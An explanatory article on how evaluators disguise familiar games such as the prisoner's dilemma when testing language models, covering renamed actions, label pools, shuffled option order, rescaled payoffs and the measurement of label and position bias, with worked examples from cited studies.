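# Disguising familiar decision problems when testing language models: action names, option order, setting and payoffs

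## What makes a decision problem recognisable

Researchers who want to know how language models make decisions often give them problems from decision theory and game theory. Many of these problems are decades old and much discussed, such as the prisoner's dilemma and Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about a choice that someone has predicted in advance. A model's training text almost certainly included both problems, along with the arguments over the right answer. When the model makes a sensible choice in a test, it may be responding to the payoffs in the question or drawing on what people have written about the problem, and researchers cannot tell which from the choice alone.

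Evaluators therefore disguise familiar problems by renaming the actions, shuffling the options, changing the setting or rescaling the payoffs, and then compare the model's choices across versions. These are surface changes, which alter the description but should leave the decision itself the same. Whether a disguise can work depends on which features make the problem recognisable.

A model receives text, called a prompt, and reads and writes it in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the sampling temperature controls how the program picks from those probabilities. At a temperature of zero, the program always picks the most probable token (greedy decoding), so the same prompt should give the same answer every time. Higher temperatures give less probable tokens a larger share. Because answers can vary at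 any temperature above zero, evaluators run a prompt many times and report how often each answer occurs. Many models also write out intermediate reasoning, called a reasoning trace, before they answer, though developers sometimes release only a summary of it.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, at the same time and without talking to each other. A very common version has the following payoffs, with the row player's payoff first in each cell.

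| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **You defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists call the reward for mutual cooperation R (3 here), the punishment for mutual defection P (1), the temptation to defect against a cooperator T (5) and the sucker's payoff for cooperating alone S (0). In the simplest definition, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), a symmetric game of this shape is a prisoner's dilemma whenever T > R > P > S, whatever the exact numbers.

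If the other player cooperates, defecting pays 5 and cooperating pays 3. If the other player defects, defecting pays 1 and cooperating pays 0. Defecting pays more in both cases, so it strictly dominates cooperating, and a player can see this without guessing what the other will do.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither player could gain by changing only their own choice. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because either player could switch and get 5 instead of 3. Nor is an outcome with one cooperator, because that player could switch and get 1 instead of 0. Mutual defection is an equilibrium, because a player who switched would get 0 instead of 1. It is the only one, even if players can randomise, because cooperating gives a lower payoff than defecting whatever the other player does. Each player therefore gets 1 in equilibrium, although both would get 3 if they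 cooperated.

The reasoning so far applies to a one-shot game, which is played only once, and it changes when the game is repeated. If both players know that the game will last exactly ten rounds, the tenth is a one-shot game and both should defect in it. Nothing they do in the ninth round can then affect the tenth, so they should defect there too, and so on back to the first. This argument, called backward induction, applies only when the players know which round is last. Suppose instead that after each round the game continues with probability p, and that the other player cooperates until the first defection and defects ever after. Steady cooperation then earns an expected total of 3/(1 − p), while defecting from the start earns 5 + p/(1 − p), so cooperation does at least as well whenever p is 1/2 or more.

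The right answer depends on whether the prompt states the total number of rounds, a detail that is easy to overlook. The standard prompt in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) specifies ten rounds with the same player. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) had models play fifty rounds, but the printed templates give no total and instruct the model to maximise its cumulative payoff over "many rounds". They then measured how far play was from mutual defection. A model that cooperates under those instructions departs from the one-shot equilibrium, but it has not obviously chosen badly.

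### The cues in a standard prompt

The prompt that Lekeas and Stamatopoulos print for the prisoner's dilemma contains nearly everything a model could use to recognise the game, except the prison setting. It opens with the game's name, then describes it as a classic social dilemma and states the equilibrium. The actions are Cooperate and Defect, in that order, and the payoffs in the matrix are 3, 0, 5 and 1.

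Any feature of this kind is a cue. The stated equilibrium goes further than a cue, since it supplies part of the textbook answer, and most prompts leave it out. The usual cues are these:

| Cue | Its usual form | Surface change aimed at it |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "Prisoner's Dilemma" | Leave the name out |
| Action words | Cooperate and Defect, or Confess and Remain silent | Rename the actions |
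| Story | Two arrested accomplices and a prosecutor's offer | Move the problem to another setting |
| Well-known numbers | 5, 3, 1, 0 | Rescale the payoffs |
| Customary order | Cooperation first, mutual cooperation in the top left cell | Randomise the order |
| Structure | T > R > P > S | None |

The numbers in the matrix above are a cue because reference works print the same ones. The matrix in the New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, for example, matches it cell for cell. The name is an obvious cue because it is so widely used. A Google Scholar search for it in 2025 returned 62,000 results, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

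Published prompts vary a good deal in how many cues they contain. The one in *Enhancing Language Agent Strategic Reasoning through Self-Play in Adversarial Games* (2025) has the game's name, the prison story, the actions Testify and Silent, and outcomes in years. Its numbers are unusual (freedom, one year, two years, three years), but they still rank in the order T, R, P, S. *Are Large Language Models Strategic Decision Makers?* (2024) uses the neutral labels A and B and writes out the payoffs in sentences. *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023) uses J for cooperation and F for defection. *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (Lorè and Heydari, 2023) puts the game into stories about business partners or friends but calls the options C and D, the initials of cooperate and defect and the letters that head the matrix in the philosophical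 literature. A change meant to remove one cue can easily leave part of it in place.

The structure is different, because the ordering T > R > P > S makes the problem a prisoner's dilemma. Raising R above T turns it into a stag hunt, which has a different right answer because a player who expects cooperation does best by cooperating too. As long as the disguise preserves the decision, a model that ranks the four payoffs can in principle work out which game it faces.

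In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, Rada and Lisý (2026) rewrote tic-tac-toe as a game about numbers. Players take turns claiming a number from 1 to 9, and whoever first holds three that sum to 15 wins. The nine numbers fit into a three-by-three magic square, whose rows, columns and diagonals all sum to 15, so every winning triple is a line on the tic-tac-toe board. GPT-5 nano, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-OSS 120B each named tic-tac-toe in 92 to 95 percent of their trace summaries. The number game is an old puzzle, which may partly explain why the models recognised it. When Rada and Lisý added 5 to every number, so that winning triples summed to 30, the shares fell to between 26 and 54 percent, although the game was otherwise the same.

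### Isomorphs

The number game is an isomorph of tic-tac-toe: the actions and outcomes of the two games match one to one, with the same payoffs, under different descriptions. For games like the prisoner's dilemma, Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Same Game, Different Story*, define the relation formally. Let the original game have action sets A₁ and A₂ and payoff functions u₁ and u₂, so that u₁(a₁, a₂) is what player 1 receives when player 1 chooses a₁ and player 2 chooses a₂. A second game, with action sets B₁ and B₂ and payoff functions v₁ and v₂, is an isomorph of it if there are one-to-one maps f₁ from A₁ onto B₁ and f₂ from A₂ onto B₂ such that, for both players i and every pair of actions,

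vᵢ(f₁(a₁), f₂(a₂)) = uᵢ(a₁, a₂).

For example, let both maps send Cooperate to J and Defect to F. Under the equation, a player who picks J against F then receives 0, a player who picks F against J receives 5, and the other payoffs carry over in the same way. F dominates J for the same reason that Defect dominated Cooperate, and F against F is the only equilibrium. Any conclusion that depends only on the payoffs still holds. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues base a robustness score on this definition, but warn that a model can be perfectly consistent across isomorphs because it ignores the game entirely.

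The definition is stricter than the everyday sense of "the same structure". In a story from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bill owns a blue cap and would prefer a red one, Rose owns a red cap and would prefer a blue one, and each decides whether to keep their own cap or give it away. If each values their own cap at V and the other's at kV, with k greater than 1, the payoffs are R = kV, P = V, S = 0 and T = V + kV. Since T > R > P > S, the exchange is a prisoner's dilemma. With V = 1 and k = 3, its payoffs match the matrix above except that T is 4 instead of 5. No choice of V and k makes them match exactly, even after rescaling, because T + S always equals R + P in the cap story, whereas in the matrix T + S is 5 and R + P is 4.

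The gap doesn't affect a one-shot player who simply follows dominance, but it can affect one who weighs how much defection gains. Against a cooperator, defecting gains 2 points in the matrix and 1 in the cap story. An evaluator who replaces the prison story with the cap story therefore changes the payoffs as well as the story, and a shift in a model's choices could come from either.

Researchers faced these questions in experiments on people long before anyone tested a language model. Liberman, Samuels and Ross, whom Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues cite, found that people cooperated at different rates in the same prisoner's dilemma depending on whether its label suggested a community or a market. Such effects are one reason experimental economists often write instructions in neutral terms, using letters instead of loaded words.

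At least for people, a new story can hide a problem's structure fairly well. In the 1970s the cognitive psychologists Hayes and Simon rewrote the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, as stories about monsters that pass globes to one another or change the globes' size. People found some of these isomorphs much harder than others, and *Thinking With a Mouse* likens isomorphic problems to optical illusions for that reason. *A Study of Transfer Between Isomorphs of the Tower of Hanoi Problem* (2000) reports that practice on one version gave no benefit on the first trial of another, and a clear benefit only by the third.

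In 2023, Akata and colleagues and Lorè and Heydari used neutral labels and varied stories in tests of language models. Around the same time, other researchers began to alter familiar tasks so that a memorised answer would be wrong. Summarising that work in *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2026) say that models could follow hypothetical premises but did worse when the premises contradicted well-established facts. The models in those early studies are long out of date, but researchers still use the method.

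### Identifying, recalling and choosing

People who say a model "recognises" a problem may mean that it identifies the problem as the prisoner's dilemma, that it recalls the standard answer, or that this answer decides its choice. These do not always occur together, and a disguise directly affects only identification.

A model can know the standard answer to a classic game without having seen the particular payoffs in a test, because the same answer holds for the whole class of games. Defection dominates in every one-shot prisoner's dilemma (T > R > P > S), so a model that has identified the game and recalled that fact does not need to compare the payoffs. *CHBench* (2025), a benchmark of strategic reasoning that includes the prisoner's dilemma and three other classic games, argues that nothing can have leaked from training, because a classic game is a class of games and not one particular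 instance. No training text covers every possible payoff matrix, but a model can still have learned the standard answer from training.

Models that recall the same literature can still make different choices. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) describes tournaments of the repeated game among models that all plainly know the literature on it. According to the study, OpenAI's model seems to have concluded from that literature that cooperation is best, while Gemini paid more attention to how long the game would last. But the literature has several standard answers, from unconditional defection to tit for tat (cooperate first, then copy the other player's last move), and two models could each be relying on a different part of it. The study therefore seems too quick to treat the difference as evidence of reasoning over memorisation.

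Models also sometimes seem to play well without identifying the game. In the number game with 5 added, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite named tic-tac-toe in only about a quarter of its trace summaries, yet 99 percent of its moves were optimal, compared with 96 percent in ordinary tic-tac-toe. Rada and Lisý add that a model may recognise a game without writing that it has, so such counts are a lower bound on recognition.

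Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found the sharpest contrast. Llama-3-8B, a small model, cooperated in 2 percent of rounds when the prompt named the prisoner's dilemma. When they presented the same payoffs and action words as a neutral two-player task, it cooperated in every round under greedy decoding. At a temperature of 0.7, it cooperated in about half, with a very wide spread between runs. Its defection apparently depended on the name. Three larger models were given prompts that stated the equilibrium, but they cooperated in every round when they had to answer in one word. Removing the statement made little or no difference. When asked to reason step by step, however, one of the three, Llama-3-70B, defected in almost every round, so whether it followed the stated equilibrium depended on how it had to reply.

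## Renaming the actions

The words Cooperate and Defect can influence a model in two ways. They are among the clearest cues that a game is a prisoner's dilemma. Cooperating also sounds morally better than defecting, whatever the payoffs, which may sway chat models because developers train them to be helpful and considerate. Renaming the actions removes both influences. If a model's choices then change, the evaluator learns that the words mattered, but not whether the model had used them to identify the game or had preferred the nicer-sounding word.

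Renaming produces an exact isomorph, since every payoff stays where it was, so the structure of the game remains as a cue.

### From label pool to recorded choice

Evaluators usually give the actions new names for each episode (a single question in a one-shot game, or all the rounds of a repeated game). The evaluator first chooses a label pool, a set of possible names such as letters, colours or shapes. For each episode, a program randomly draws two names from the pool and randomly assigns one to each action. It saves the assignment and the random seed (the number that starts the draw) so that other researchers can recreate the same version and test another model on it.

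Suppose the pool consists of letters, and the program draws K for Cooperate and V for Defect. In the third round, the prompt might read:

> You and another player each pick K or V at the same time. If you both pick K, you get 3 points each. If you both pick V, you get 1 point each. If you pick different letters, the one who picked K gets 0 points and the one who picked V gets 5. Round 1: you picked K, the other player picked K. Round 2: you picked K, the other player picked V. What do you pick in round 3? Reply with one letter, K or V.

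If the model replies V, the program looks up the saved assignment and records a defection. In the next episode V might stand for Cooperate, or the program might draw two other letters.

The names have to stay fixed within an episode because the history refers to them. Suppose V means defect in round 2 and the other player chooses it. If V meant cooperate from round 3 onward, the model would read that the other player had cooperated in round 2. A prompt in *Position* (2024), which tests how well models predict and adapt to other players, uses the same names, Option J and Option F, in the rules and in the record of past rounds. The model is then asked for a summary that would help to guess which option the other player will choose next.

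Both players' actions should normally get the same names. The definition of an isomorph allows different names, such as K and V for the model and M and Q for the other player, but it would then be less obvious that both players have the same options. Some arguments for cooperating depend on that symmetry, such as the argument that a copy of the model will probably make the same choice.

An evaluator who renames the actions can easily miss some of the old names. In the prisoner's dilemma prompt that Lekeas and Stamatopoulos print, the action words appear in the list of actions, the headings of the payoff matrix, the history, the instruction on how to answer and the description of the game, where a search for "Cooperate" would not find "mutual cooperation". By round 50 the history alone contains 98 action words, while the name of the game appears once in the whole prompt. An evaluator can avoid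 most omissions by writing the prompt as a template with blanks for the names, instead of replacing words in a finished prompt.

Search and replace also fails when a label already refers to something else in the prompt. Many prompts call the participants Player A and Player B, so an action called A would be ambiguous.

The last step is to turn the reply back into an action. Models may write "k", "Option K" or "I pick K" when the instruction asks for one letter, so the program that reads the replies has to accept small variations. One such program, in a study of invented tools described below, ignores case and drops articles such as "a" before an object's name, which works well unless the label is itself the letter "a". Replies that match neither name should be counted separately as invalid, because assigning them to the nearest action would bias the result. A reply of "Defect" to the prompt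 above is invalid, but it also shows that the model identified the game.

In repeated games, a model's own reasoning can also bring back the original action names. A model may write in round 1 that K is cooperation and V is defection. If the evaluator includes that reasoning in the prompt for round 2, those words remain in the history for the rest of the episode. The evaluator can prevent this by keeping only the choices in the history.

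Many published prompts disguise the game only partly. The prompt in *Nicer Than Humans* (2024) describes "a multi-round game" without naming it, but keeps the actions Cooperate and Defect and the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. Whether a partial disguise has any effect depends on which cues a model responds to.

### Removing cues one step at a time

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos tested this with five versions of their prompt, from one that named the game to one that called the actions Circle and Square. They used four openly available models, Llama-3-8B and Llama-3-70B from Meta and Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B from Alibaba. The number before the "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts. All four models date from 2024 and are far weaker than the leading models of 2026, so their cooperation rates are a poor guide to what current models would do, but the experiment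 is still a useful test of the method.

In each run, a model played fifty rounds against a copy of itself and answered in one word. Each prompt had one run under greedy decoding and three to five runs at a temperature of 0.7. The table gives ranges of rates for one of the two players at a temperature of 0.7. The first four rows share a single range, which covers all three larger models and all four prompts.

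| Game named | Equilibrium stated | Payoffs (R, S, T, P) | Action words | Cooperation, three larger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 3, 0, 5, 1 | Cooperate, Defect | 89–100% |
| Yes | No | 3, 0, 5, 1 | Cooperate, Defect | 89–100% |
| No | No | 3, 0, 5, 1 | Cooperate, Defect | 89–100% |
| No | No | 7, 1, 11, 3 | Cooperate, Defect | 89–100% |
| No | No | 7, 1, 11, 3 (implied) | Circle, Square | 36–52% |

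The payoffs 7, 1, 11 and 3 come from doubling each original payoff and adding 1, which keeps them in the same order. The appendix prints the neutral template but not the payoffs used with Circle and Square in this experiment. They presumably stayed at the rescaled values, since Lekeas and Stamatopoulos describe the last change as a single-factor swap. The comparison would still hold if the payoffs had gone back to 3, 0, 5 and 1. The prompt would then differ from the unnamed one with the original payoffs only in the action words, and the larger models cooperated at least 89 percent of the time on that prompt too.

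For these three models, removing the two action words made a large difference, while removing the name, the stated equilibrium and the well-known numbers made little. The sample is small, with three to five observations per model and prompt. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos count each run as one observation because its rounds depend on one another, as each choice becomes part of the history. But even the smallest drop compatible with the ranges is 37 percentage points, from 89 to 52 percent.

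Any argument for cooperating in a game of unstated length applies equally when the actions are named Circle and Square, because the decision is the same. The comparison therefore doesn't depend on whether cooperation is the right choice.

The models still cooperated in between a third and a half of rounds once the words were gone, whereas a player who followed dominance would have cooperated in almost none. Rates like these are hard to interpret because a model could produce them by alternating between the actions, responding to its opponent or choosing more or less at random. It might also always pick Circle, which would average out to 50 percent cooperation if Circle stood for cooperation in half of the runs. Evaluators can check for this by reporting how often a model picked each name as well as how often it cooperated.

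Lekeas and Stamatopoulos also left some combinations of cues untested. They removed the cues cumulatively, so the action words disappeared only after everything else had. No prompt combined the name "Prisoner's Dilemma" with Circle and Square, where the name might have been enough to restore cooperation. Testing every combination of the four cues would take sixteen prompts instead of five.

Llama-3-8B shows why the missing combinations matter. As the previous section described, it stopped defecting almost constantly when the game's name was removed, even though the actions were still called Cooperate and Defect. Its sampled runs of the unnamed game varied widely, probably because it was playing against a copy of itself. If both copies happen to cooperate at first, that history gives each a reason to keep cooperating, while an early defection can lead both to keep defecting. The name appears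 to be the important cue for this model but appears hardly to matter for the larger ones, so an evaluator's conclusion would depend on which models they tested.

The experiment also can't show whether the larger models recognised the prisoner's dilemma from its action words or favoured the word Cooperate for its ordinary meaning. Readings from inside the same models offer some further evidence, and another change of names could help too. An evaluator could call the actions Help and Exploit, which have similar moral connotations but are not the standard names in the literature. If cooperation stayed near 100 percent, the connotations would be the more likely explanation, and if it fell to the level seen with Circle and Square, recognition would be more likely.

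A stricter test swaps the original names, so that Cooperate becomes the action with the higher payoff whatever the other player does. A model that still picks Cooperate nearly every time is responding to the name. If the model switches to Defect, the result is harder to interpret, because the model might have worked through the payoffs or might have recognised a familiar game with the wrong labels.

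### Words, strings and letters

Circle and Square are only one possible pair of names, and a poor choice can introduce new problems. The clearest comparison of different sets of names comes from a game that isn't based on a famous one. In *LOMEKWI*, Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu (2026) had models open every door in a vault within a limited number of actions. Searching a door turns up a key and a shard, and one pair of shards combines into a machine that can produce the key to any door. The study measured whether models would discover the machine, so the program gave the doors, keys, shards and machine new names in each episode to stop the models from guessing an object's function from its name.

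Before the main experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 played 40 episodes with each of three label pools. Only the names of the vaults differed between pools.

| Label pool | Examples | Episodes solved |
|---|---|---|
| Pronounceable nonsense words | mifkand, skond | 24 of 40 |
| Random strings of letters and digits | 5GOSZE6r | 0 of 40 |
| Single letters | k, x | 26 of 40 |

The model clearly did worst with the random strings. According to Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues, it lost track of what it was holding, misremembered names and tried to act on objects that did not exist. The game's rules probably made this worse, since four turns in a row without a readable action ended the episode. A model that cannot copy a name correctly therefore gets the same score as one that cannot solve the puzzle, which is a good reason to count invalid answers separately.

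The result may overstate the risk for simpler problems. An episode in the vault involved five to seven names, used over dozens of actions. In a prisoner's dilemma, the model only has to reproduce one of two names, and both usually appear in the last line of the prompt. Even so, random strings have no obvious advantage over letters that would justify the risk.

The difference between 24 of 40 episodes solved with nonsense words (60 percent) and 26 of 40 with letters (65 percent) could be due to chance. With samples this small, the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference runs from about 16 points in favour of the words to about 26 points in favour of the letters. An evaluator would need nearly 1,500 episodes with each pool to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points.

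The argument for letters therefore depends on the transcripts. The nonsense words sounded like names from a fantasy novel, and the model made up a fantasy game to go with them. In an episode that Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues call representative, it invented a hint about fusing three objects into a "masterglyph", then a "rune-sphere" that could reset the vault and a "wardbane" for destroying a magical ward. In other cases it produced its own victory messages. The model still solved many of the episodes with nonsense words, but often by brute force. The researchers report no inventions or tracking errors with single letters.

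This is good evidence that nonsense words can distort a model's reasoning, but it is only qualitative. The study does not report how many episodes contained inventions, and it compared the pools on a single model. Nonsense words might also cause less trouble in a matrix game, because a table of points is less likely to prompt a fantasy story than a vault full of keys and shards. The vault game had no well-known original to hide, so the comparison shows which names a model can work with, but not which ones best disguise a familiar problem.

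Making nonsense words meaningless is also harder than it looks. The program rejected candidates that began or ended with a real four-letter word, and required names to differ from one another by at least three single-character edits. But one of the study's examples, "varmkey", passed the filter because "key" has only three letters, even though keys are among the objects that the new names were supposed to conceal.

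### What a letter still suggests

Single letters have associations too. A comes first in the alphabet and is the best grade in many schools, so a model might favour an option called A for reasons unrelated to its payoff. C and D still suggest "cooperate" and "defect", as the previous section noted.

In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata and colleagues followed Binz and Schulz in calling the options F and J, so that the names would not influence the models. They used the same two letters in all 144 of their games and asked for a one-token answer. Short names of equal length suit this format because the first token of the reply is the whole choice. With a pair such as Cooperate and Defect, one name may take more tokens than the other, and any analysis of token probabilities has to allow for the difference.

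F and J are better than A and B, but they are not entirely neutral. F is a failing grade in American schools, and in the prisoner's dilemma it stood for defection. In the same study's Battle of the Sexes, where two people want to spend the evening together but prefer different events, F stood for football. The prompt did not mention football, so the initial probably revealed little, though a random draw would have removed even that connection.

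Keeping the same names throughout creates a more general problem, because a model that favors the letter J will look cooperative if J always means cooperation. Akata and colleagues therefore repeated their main tests with other letters and with numbers. They also changed the order of the options and described the payoffs as points, dollars or coins. GPT-4's main habits persisted. It still refused to cooperate again with a player who had defected once, and it still failed to take turns in the Battle of the Sexes.

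A further check in the Battle of the Sexes gives better evidence on whether the letters drove GPT-4's choices. Akata and colleagues gradually changed the payoffs until the option that had been worse for GPT-4 became the better one. GPT-4 still chose a single option round after round, but it switched to the one that now gave it the higher payoff. A model that simply preferred the letter F or J would not have switched. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so this result is little evidence about current models, but an evaluator can run the same check on any model.

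A two-player game between Option J and Option F may also be recognisable by now as a standard experiment from the research literature. *Position* used the same letters as the study, in a repeated game with a very similar prompt, and models have since had the chance to train on both papers. Drawing the names at random for each episode avoids this problem, provided the rest of the prompt doesn't follow the published wording too closely.

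Some researchers use colours as action names. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) calls its actions Blue and Yellow and describes the prisoner's dilemma only as a "two-option game for points", to reduce framing effects. Colours are easy to copy and have no obvious connection with the game. But blue is a very common favourite colour, and a model trained on human writing could have learned that preference. Blue is the cooperative action in the printed prompt, so if every run used that assignment, any preference for blue would count as cooperation.

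### Putting a pool together

For a problem with two actions, single letters are usually a sensible default, because models can copy them reliably and they offer little material for a story. The evaluator can remove the letters with the most obvious associations before drawing any names. For the prisoner's dilemma, a cautious list of exclusions would look like this:

| Letters removed | Reason |
|---|---|
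| A, B, Z | Suggest first, second and last; A and B are also common names for players |
| C, D | Initials of cooperate and defect |
| R, S, T, P | Standard symbols for the four payoffs; S and T also begin "silent" and "testify" |
| F, X | Suggest a failing grade or a wrong answer |
| Y, N | Suggest yes and no |
| W, L | Suggest win and lose |
| I, O | Easily confused with a pronoun or with the digits 1 and 0 |

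Nine letters remain: E, G, H, J, K, M, Q, U and V. Any of the nine can stand for cooperation and any of the other eight for defection, which gives 72 possible assignments. Some of the exclusions may be unnecessary, because nobody has shown that models respond to each of these associations, but they do almost no harm as long as enough letters are left. The list of exclusions also depends on the problem. In a stag hunt, where the usual actions are Stag and Hare, H would also have to be excluded.

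Random assignment deals with associations the evaluator has not thought of. If a model slightly prefers K, this will raise the measured cooperation rate in some episodes and lower it in others, and over many episodes the effects cancel out on average. They may not cancel out over a few episodes. With two fixed names and three episodes, there is a one in four chance that the same name will stand for cooperation every time, and with five episodes the chance is still one in sixteen. An evaluator who can run only a few episodes should use both assignments equally often, which is known as counterbalancing, instead of leaving the balance to chance.

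Averaging also can't distinguish a model that always picks whichever of the two letters comes earlier in the alphabet from one that tosses a coin. However many episodes are run, both will have a cooperation rate of about 50 percent. This average is free of label bias, but the evaluator can't learn from it how either model responds to the payoffs.

Label bias is therefore worth measuring directly before the main experiment. The evaluator can give the model a version in which both actions pay 3 points whatever the other player does, so the payoffs give no reason to prefer either. Models can favour a position as well as a letter, so the evaluator also needs to vary which name comes first. A model with no label bias should then pick each name about half the time. With 200 independent one-shot runs, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, so picking one name 65 percent of the time would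 be clear evidence of bias. The bias may disappear when the payoffs differ, because the model can then use them to choose. Names that pass the test are still the safer choice, especially when the payoffs are close.

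## Randomising the order of options and payoffs

Each option has a role in the game (cooperating or defecting), a name and a position in the list. If every run uses the same prompt, each role always has the same name and position. Suppose the prompt calls cooperation K and lists it first, and a model picks K in 80 percent of runs. The model may favour cooperation, the letter K or whatever comes first (position bias), and the evaluator can't find out which by running the same prompt again. Random names separate the role from the name, but the evaluator also has to vary the order to separate the role from the position.

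### Crossing names with orders

With two actions, there are two ways to assign the names and two orders in which to list the options, which makes four versions of the prompt. Each version has its own cooperation rate.

| Name for cooperation | Position of cooperation | Options in the prompt | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| K | First | K or V | p₁ |
| K | Second | V or K | p₂ |
| V | First | V or K | p₃ |
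| V | Second | K or V | p₄ |

If the evaluator runs each version equally often, they can separate the effects of role, name and position by averaging the model's rates of cooperating, picking K and picking the first option across the versions. Where V means cooperation, the model picks K when it defects, so its rate of picking K is 1 − p₃ or 1 − p₄. The evaluator can calculate the rate of picking the first option in the same way.

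- Share of cooperation: (p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄)/4
- Share of K: (p₁ + p₂ + (1 − p₃) + (1 − p₄))/4
- Share of the first option: (p₁ + (1 − p₂) + p₃ + (1 − p₄))/4

Suppose the four rates are 90, 50, 70 and 30 percent. The model cooperates 60 percent of the time, picks K 60 percent of the time and picks the first option 70 percent of the time. Measured from 50 percent, the role accounts for 10 points, the letter for 10 and the position for 20. Together, these effects reproduce the four rates. For example, when cooperation is called K and comes first, the rate is 50 + 10 + 10 + 20 = 90 percent. The effects do not always add up this way. The evaluator can check by computing (p₁ − p₂ − p₃ + p₄)/4, which is zero here. A value far from zero means that how often the model cooperates depends on whether the prompt reads "K or V" or "V or K".

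A model that ignores the payoffs and always picks the first option would cooperate in every run when cooperation is listed first and in none when it is listed second.

| Habit | p₁ | p₂ | p₃ | p₄ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the first option | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Always picks K | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

An evaluator who saw only the averages could conclude that all three models were deliberately mixing cooperation and defection. Counterbalancing stops the bias from favouring either action, but the bias still influences every choice, so evaluators should report the four rates separately as well as their average.

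A weaker bias distorts the average too. Suppose that in 40 percent of runs a model picks the first option regardless of the payoffs, and in the rest it chooses based on the payoffs and defects. It cooperates 40 percent of the time when cooperation is listed first and never when it is listed second, so the average is 20 percent instead of the zero it would be without the bias. If the evaluator then changes the payoffs so that the model cooperates in all the runs where it chooses based on them, the two rates become 100 and 60 percent, and the average is 80. The average rises by only 60 points, even though the model's payoff-based choice has completely reversed.

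Splitting the runs over four prompt versions gives an overall average at least as precise as using one version for all of them. The rate for each version is less certain, with a standard error of up to 7 percentage points at 50 runs per version.

*Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (2026) uses a similar design for survey questions, with two assignments of the labels A and B and two orders of the questions. It converts every answer back to the original option before pooling, but also keeps separate results for each assignment. *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?* (2026) instead changes one feature at a time and leaves the others at their usual values. For a game with two actions, this would only reduce the number of versions from four to three, and the evaluator could no longer check whether the effect of changing both features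 equals the sum of their separate effects.

### Payoff lines

The options usually appear in several places in a prompt. In the sample prompt in the previous section, K comes before V in the list of options, in the payoffs for matching choices, in the payoffs for different choices and in the instruction on how to reply. An evaluator who reverses only the last of these has changed very little. A full reversal of the one-shot version would read:

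> You and another player each pick V or K at the same time. If you both pick V, you get 1 point each. If you both pick K, you get 3 points each. If you pick different letters, the one who picked V gets 5 points and the one who picked K gets 0. What do you pick? Reply with one letter, V or K.

Many prompts give each of the four outcomes its own line, and these lines can appear in 24 orders. Combining every order with the four versions above would take 96 prompts. The simplest alternative is to let the payoff lines follow the order of the options, as in the reversed prompt. A position effect could then come from the payoff lines or the final instruction, and the evaluator can't tell which. The evaluator can separate the two by reversing the payoff lines independently, which takes eight versions. If the evaluator doesn't need to measure the effect of payoff order, a program can choose the order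 of the lines at random for each episode and save it with the names.

### Letter or position

The 2024 study *Are Large Language Models Strategic Decision Makers?* used every combination of which label came first, A or B, and which label meant cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma. The prompts also stated whether each player cared about their own gain or the common gain. Each model answered each of the resulting 16 prompts 100 times. The following shares are averages of the published rates for prompts that asked for an answer without reasoning.

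| Model | Picked A | Picked the first option | Cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 33% | 83% | 42% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 20% | 55% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 53% | 28% | 72% |
| Llama-3-8B | 75% | 75% | 50% |

GPT-3.5 strongly favoured the first option and GPT-4o the second, while GPT-4 Turbo mainly favoured the letter B. Llama-3-8B cooperated exactly half the time, but not by choosing at random. The published rates imply that, regardless of the payoffs, it always picked A when told to care about its own gain and always picked the first option when told to care about the common gain.

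Adding the game's name to the prompt also weakened GPT-4o's biases, probably because the model could draw on what it knew about the game. The models tested are long out of date, but removing such cues may still increase position bias, which is a good reason to counterbalance every disguised version.

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, tested newer models in repeated games with two actions, A and B, and randomly drawn payoffs, so neither letter had a fixed role. They trained a simple program to read the model's estimate of its opponent's strategy from its internal activity, and worked out which action would have the highest payoff if that estimate were right. The model often gave A a probability above 90 percent when A was the best action, but when B was best, its probability was much lower and varied widely.

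A always came first in those prompts, so a preference for the first option would have produced the same result. Sobotka and colleagues repeated the test with B first. The extra probability stayed with A, so they concluded that the bias was towards the letter, not the position. They also tried the labels Z and Y, but for those runs they report only how well the models inferred facts such as the opponent's strategy, and the labels hardly affected this. It is unclear whether a model that favours A would also favour Z or Y.

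The bias towards A appeared in Llama 3.1 70B, but GPT-5.4 mini, answering without reasoning, leaned towards B. B was also the second option, so this could be a preference for the letter or for the position. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned before answering, showed little bias of this kind.

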